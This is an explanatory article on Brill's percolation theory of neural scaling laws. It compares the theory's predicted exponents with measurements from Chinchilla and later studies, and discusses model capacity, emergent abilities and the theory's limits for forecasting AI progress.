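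A further problem with judging any theory by its loss curves is that a model can produce scaling laws without learning any features. A 2022 model by Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully, which Brill cites, does this using fixed random features and data whose variation is spread over many directions according to a power law. A correct exponent therefore would not show that a network had learned the clusters Brill describes, or anything useful. Evidence about a network's internal features would be more informative, which is a reason to take the 2025 predictions seriously even though they remain largely untested.

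### Reception

Barkeshli and colleagues and Cagnetta and colleagues report results that bear on Brill's question, but neither group cites him or replies to his argument. Brill and Carlson do cite Cagnetta and colleagues in their 2026 percolation paper, listing their work among models of hierarchical data. The tests of the percolation model described above all come from Brill, his co-author or the project he mentored.

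When Brill announced the theory on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, he named three next steps: testing its predictions on more realistic toy models, exploring its implications for interpretability, and extending it to data in which successive examples come from the same context. The SPAR project attempted the first, and the 2025 and 2026 papers addressed the second. The third could help explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Brill suggested in the 2024 paper that a network might then have to divide its capacity between modelling the data as a whole and learning from the current context, but neither later paper develops the idea.

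## What does the theory say about language models and forecasting AI abilities?

Brill expects the theory to suit language models because they handle many unrelated tasks. He suggests that natural language lies below the percolation threshold, where data fall into many separate clusters. As evidence, he cites Hyejin Youn and colleagues, who compared word meanings across many languages in 2016 and found groups of closely related concepts with almost no links between the groups. This evidence is only suggestive, because a cluster in Brill's model is a set of whole inputs that share a function, not a set of related words.

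Comparing exponents is a more direct check. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla study, which fitted the losses of many language models with the formula

L = E + A/P^a + B/T^b

Here P is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and E is the lowest possible loss. They reported an exponent a of 0.34 for model size and an exponent b of 0.28 for data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2024 and got 0.35 for a and 0.37 for b, each with an uncertainty of 0.02.

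Brill predicts a scaling exponent of 0.5 for data. Halving the data term of the loss would then take four times as much data, compared with about 6.5 times as much if the exponent is 0.37. Brill concludes that language models could still become somewhat more efficient at learning from data.

Measured scaling exponents are a weak test of the theory. Brill derives the exponents for an ideal learner, so a lower measurement can always be explained by real networks falling short of the ideal. Only an exponent reliably above 0.5 would count against the theory. The prediction also requires α to be 1, which does not follow from the random lattice unless clusters enter the data in proportion to their size.

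### Newer measurements

The Chinchilla fits describe models from 2022 or earlier. Measurements from 2026 give a wide range of exponents for data:

| Measurement or prediction | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 reanalysis | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues | – | 0.41 on average |
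| Two-layer transformers on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues | – | about 0.19 |
| Wikipedia articles, Cagnetta and colleagues | – | about 0.14 |
| Brill's prediction | 0.387 or 1 | 0.5 |

In their refit, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6. Their two-layer transformers gave 0.48 to 0.55. These results fit Brill's theory better than the 0.37 he used, but they are weak evidence for clusters because the same group got 0.55 from sequences that preserved only the frequencies of adjacent word pairs. Such sequences lack the varied contexts that Brill's theory is about. The training method also affects the exponents. When the group used a different rule for setting initial weights and learning rates, the exponent for model size on web text was about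 0.50 instead of 0.35.

Cagnetta and colleagues report much lower exponents. They seem to have fitted the loss without subtracting a floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this can make the fitted exponent less than half the true value. But even doubled, these exponents would be below 0.4.

Developers usually increase model size and data together, so the exponent for compute may be more useful to them. Training compute is roughly proportional to P × T. If a developer divides it optimally between model size and data, the avoidable loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent ab/(a + b). Brill's exponents give 0.22 or 0.33, depending on which of his figures for model size is right. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated 0.16 by one method and 0.18 by another from the Chinchilla data. By their estimates, ten times as much compute would leave 66 to 69 percent of the avoidable loss, compared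 with about 60 or 46 percent by Brill's figures.

Some published exponents look far lower than this. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists several compute exponents near 0.05 from earlier work. Values this low tend to come from pure power laws, which have no term for unavoidable loss. They are not comparable with Brill's exponents, which describe only the avoidable loss.

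### Does capacity grow with parameters or with width?

Brill's law for model size concerns degrees of freedom, N, while experimenters count parameters, P. He has several reasons to doubt that the two are proportional. A very narrow layer limits how much information can pass through a network, however many parameters the other layers have. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, can reduce capacity without removing any parameters. Scaling laws are also cleaner when researchers leave the parameters that convert tokens into numbers out of the count.

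Brill considers two conversions between N and P. In the limit of infinite width, a network's output depends on as many fixed random features as it has parameters, so N equals P and the exponent is 1. But Brill wants to explain learned features, and networks in that limit generally don't learn new ones. When a network learns features, the features constrain one another, so he conjectures that N is smaller than P.

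The other conversion makes N proportional to the network's width, on the idea that transformers store associations in layers whose size grows with width. Brill found that width in the Chinchilla models grew as P^0.387, so the predicted exponent is 0.387, close to the measured 0.35. But this prediction depends on how DeepMind chose to scale depth and width. A transformer's parameter count, leaving out the token table, is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so the predicted exponent is 0.5 if a developer increases only the width and 0.33 if depth and width grow in proportion.

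This conversion fits the two-layer transformers trained by Barkeshli and colleagues less well. Their networks ranged in width from 64 to 2,048, a 32-fold increase. Much of a small network's parameter count is in its token table, which grows only in proportion to width, so the total parameter count grew roughly 50- to 60-fold. The conversion therefore predicts an exponent of 0.8 to 0.9, but they measured 0.35. Imperfect training could explain the shortfall, but the close match for Chinchilla would then look like a coincidence.

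Song, Liu and colleagues also measure capacity in neurons instead of parameters. In toy problems, they found that the loss on a subtask was inversely proportional to the number of neurons allocated to it, and that the ratios between the subtasks' neuron counts stayed fixed as networks grew. Both findings fit Brill's formulas for ReLU networks, at least for clusters the network has begun to learn. However, their model reproduces the Chinchilla scaling law without percolation, so matching that law doesn't specifically support Brill's account of the data. Until somebody can measure N independently, the exponent for model size hardly tests his theory.

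### Why might abilities appear suddenly?

An emergent ability appears abruptly at some scale, although the average loss falls smoothly. The quanta account explains this by how many quanta a prediction depends on. Michaud and colleagues use terms from genetics, calling a prediction "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on several. A monogenic prediction should improve in one step when the network learns its quantum, while a polygenic one should improve gradually.

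In Brill's theory, a network may begin to learn a cluster at a definite size, but it then improves gradually while learning many other clusters in parallel. If α and c/D are both 1, as he expects for ReLU networks, then by his formulas a network begins to learn the tenth-largest cluster when its capacity N is about 23. Its loss on that cluster starts to fall abruptly at that point, but it doesn't halve until N reaches 60, and it falls to a tenth only at about 460, a twentyfold increase in capacity.

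If Brill is right, we can't tell from a smooth curve whether a task depends on one quantum or many. This undermines Michaud and colleagues' reading of gradual improvement as a sign of several quanta. Brill adds that behaviour can also be polygenic because an ambiguous or incomplete input may be compatible with several clusters. The best prediction is then a mixture of the outputs of each cluster's function.

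Brill allows for abrupt gains where a network exploits memorised surface patterns, because his theory doesn't predict how those scale. This limit is reasonable, but it means that a sudden jump would not refute the theory unless researchers could show that the network wasn't using such patterns.

Some apparent jumps in ability may come from how researchers score a test. Brill cites Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who argued in 2023 that emergent abilities may be artefacts of discontinuous metrics. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80 to 95 to 99 percent, and the tokens are independent, the score rises from 11 to 60 to 90 percent. This fits Brill's theory, in which the underlying skill improves smoothly.

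Chance may also partly explain sudden jumps in ability. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, a workshop paper, attributes them to random variation between training runs. On a task that tests whether networks can handle longer inputs than those in training, some random seeds produced steady improvement with scale and others produced a sudden jump. Michaud and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about their own sharpest curves. They had only one run at each model size, so a drop in loss on a single token could have been noise.

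In a comment on the LessWrong post *Dmitry's koan*, Brill described how a real jump could happen. An algorithm might be efficient but need a large fixed amount of capacity, so that it could emerge and become dominant only at some critical model size. For example, suppose memorising takes one unit of capacity per case, while a general algorithm takes 1,000 units to set up and then handles every case. A network with 500 units to spare can only memorise, but one with slightly more than 1,000 can switch to the algorithm. Brill suggested that in-context learning might be a realistic example.

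In the percolation model, a single unit is enough to begin learning any cluster, so the model leaves out abilities that need a larger minimum number of units before learning can begin. A forecaster who relied on it alone could therefore miss these abilities, which would be the hardest to anticipate.

### What could a forecaster use?

Brill cites forecasting work such as the "direct approach" that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, which uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI might need. If Brill's exponents were right, a forecaster using this approach could learn from them how much steeper the scaling curves could become.

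A ceiling on the exponent would not limit the constants A and B. At an exponent of 0.5, a training method that halved B would help as much as quadrupling the data, and the theory doesn't predict how many such improvements remain. A ceiling on the exponent also doesn't imply a ceiling on ability.

Other theories also imply different limits on performance. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the statistics of a body of text set a fundamental limit on how well language models can learn from it, and their exponents for data are less than half of Brill's. They also point out that on simple hierarchical data, convolutional networks can beat the limit that holds for transformers, because convolutional networks apply the same pattern detectors at every position. An undiscovered architecture might similarly beat the limit for language.

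Brill's ceiling for data assumes that training examples are sampled at random, and he names two ways to exceed it. One is data pruning, or removing examples that do little to improve the network. Random sampling gives the smaller clusters fewer examples than would be ideal. If a developer could recognise the clusters and choose examples in the ideal proportions, the loss would fall as fast with more data as it does with more capacity. For a ReLU network with α = 1, the exponent would be close to 1 instead of 0.5, and ten times as much data would reduce the avoidable loss nearly tenfold.

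Pruning requires someone to collect the examples first, which matters for forecasts. The hundredth-largest cluster would turn up only about once in 16,000 random examples. Pruning therefore saves training compute but helps much less if progress is limited by the supply of data. In active learning, Brill's other route, the learner requests the examples it needs. This could avoid the search through random examples if people or machines can supply rare ones on demand.

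An experiment in particle physics shows that the choice of data can change how networks scale. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compares networks that learned to classify simulated particle jets from scratch with networks that had first trained on a chosen mix of other jets. The best use of extra compute for the networks trained from scratch was to increase model size and data about equally, while for the pretrained networks it was much better to put most of it into data. The best division depends on the ratio of the scaling exponents for model size and data, so pretraining must have changed at least one of them. This is a reason not to treat the exponents as fixed, though it doesn't show that the loss fell faster overall.

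### What is missing from a forecast?

Forecasting abilities also requires a way to predict what a model can do from its loss, and the theory doesn't provide one. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The version of the Chinchilla formula that Barkeshli and colleagues fitted gives it a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Ten times as much data would lower the loss by about 0.04, or by about 0.05 if the exponent were 0.5 from that point on. We can't tell from either number which new tasks the better model could perform.

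The theory also assumes perfect training, with the other resources unlimited. Brill acknowledges that developers usually increase size and data together and probably don't train until the network stops improving. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay about pretraining, argues that how much detail a model learns depends on its capacity, how well signals travel through the network, and how noisy the updates are. In the SPAR project, neural networks mostly fell short of the predicted exponent even on a single cluster, which may show how much such things matter.

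Reinforcement learning is a larger omission. Brill's loss measures errors on a fixed distribution of data, but in reinforcement learning a model makes attempts and training rewards the successful ones, so its data change as it improves. The same essay sets the subject aside with the remark that it "changes the game yet again". The theory also has no term for the computation a model uses while answering a question. Brill hasn't derived a law for this, but he has said it would be interesting to study as another kind of scale, and gave the example of a system like AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves before it plays.

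Brill gives no dated forecast of AI progress in his 2024 paper, his 2025 paper on representations, his 2026 paper with Carlson, or his forum posts and comments. To get a date from his exponents, a forecaster would need separate estimates of how fast compute and data will grow, how much training methods will improve, and what loss a given ability requires.
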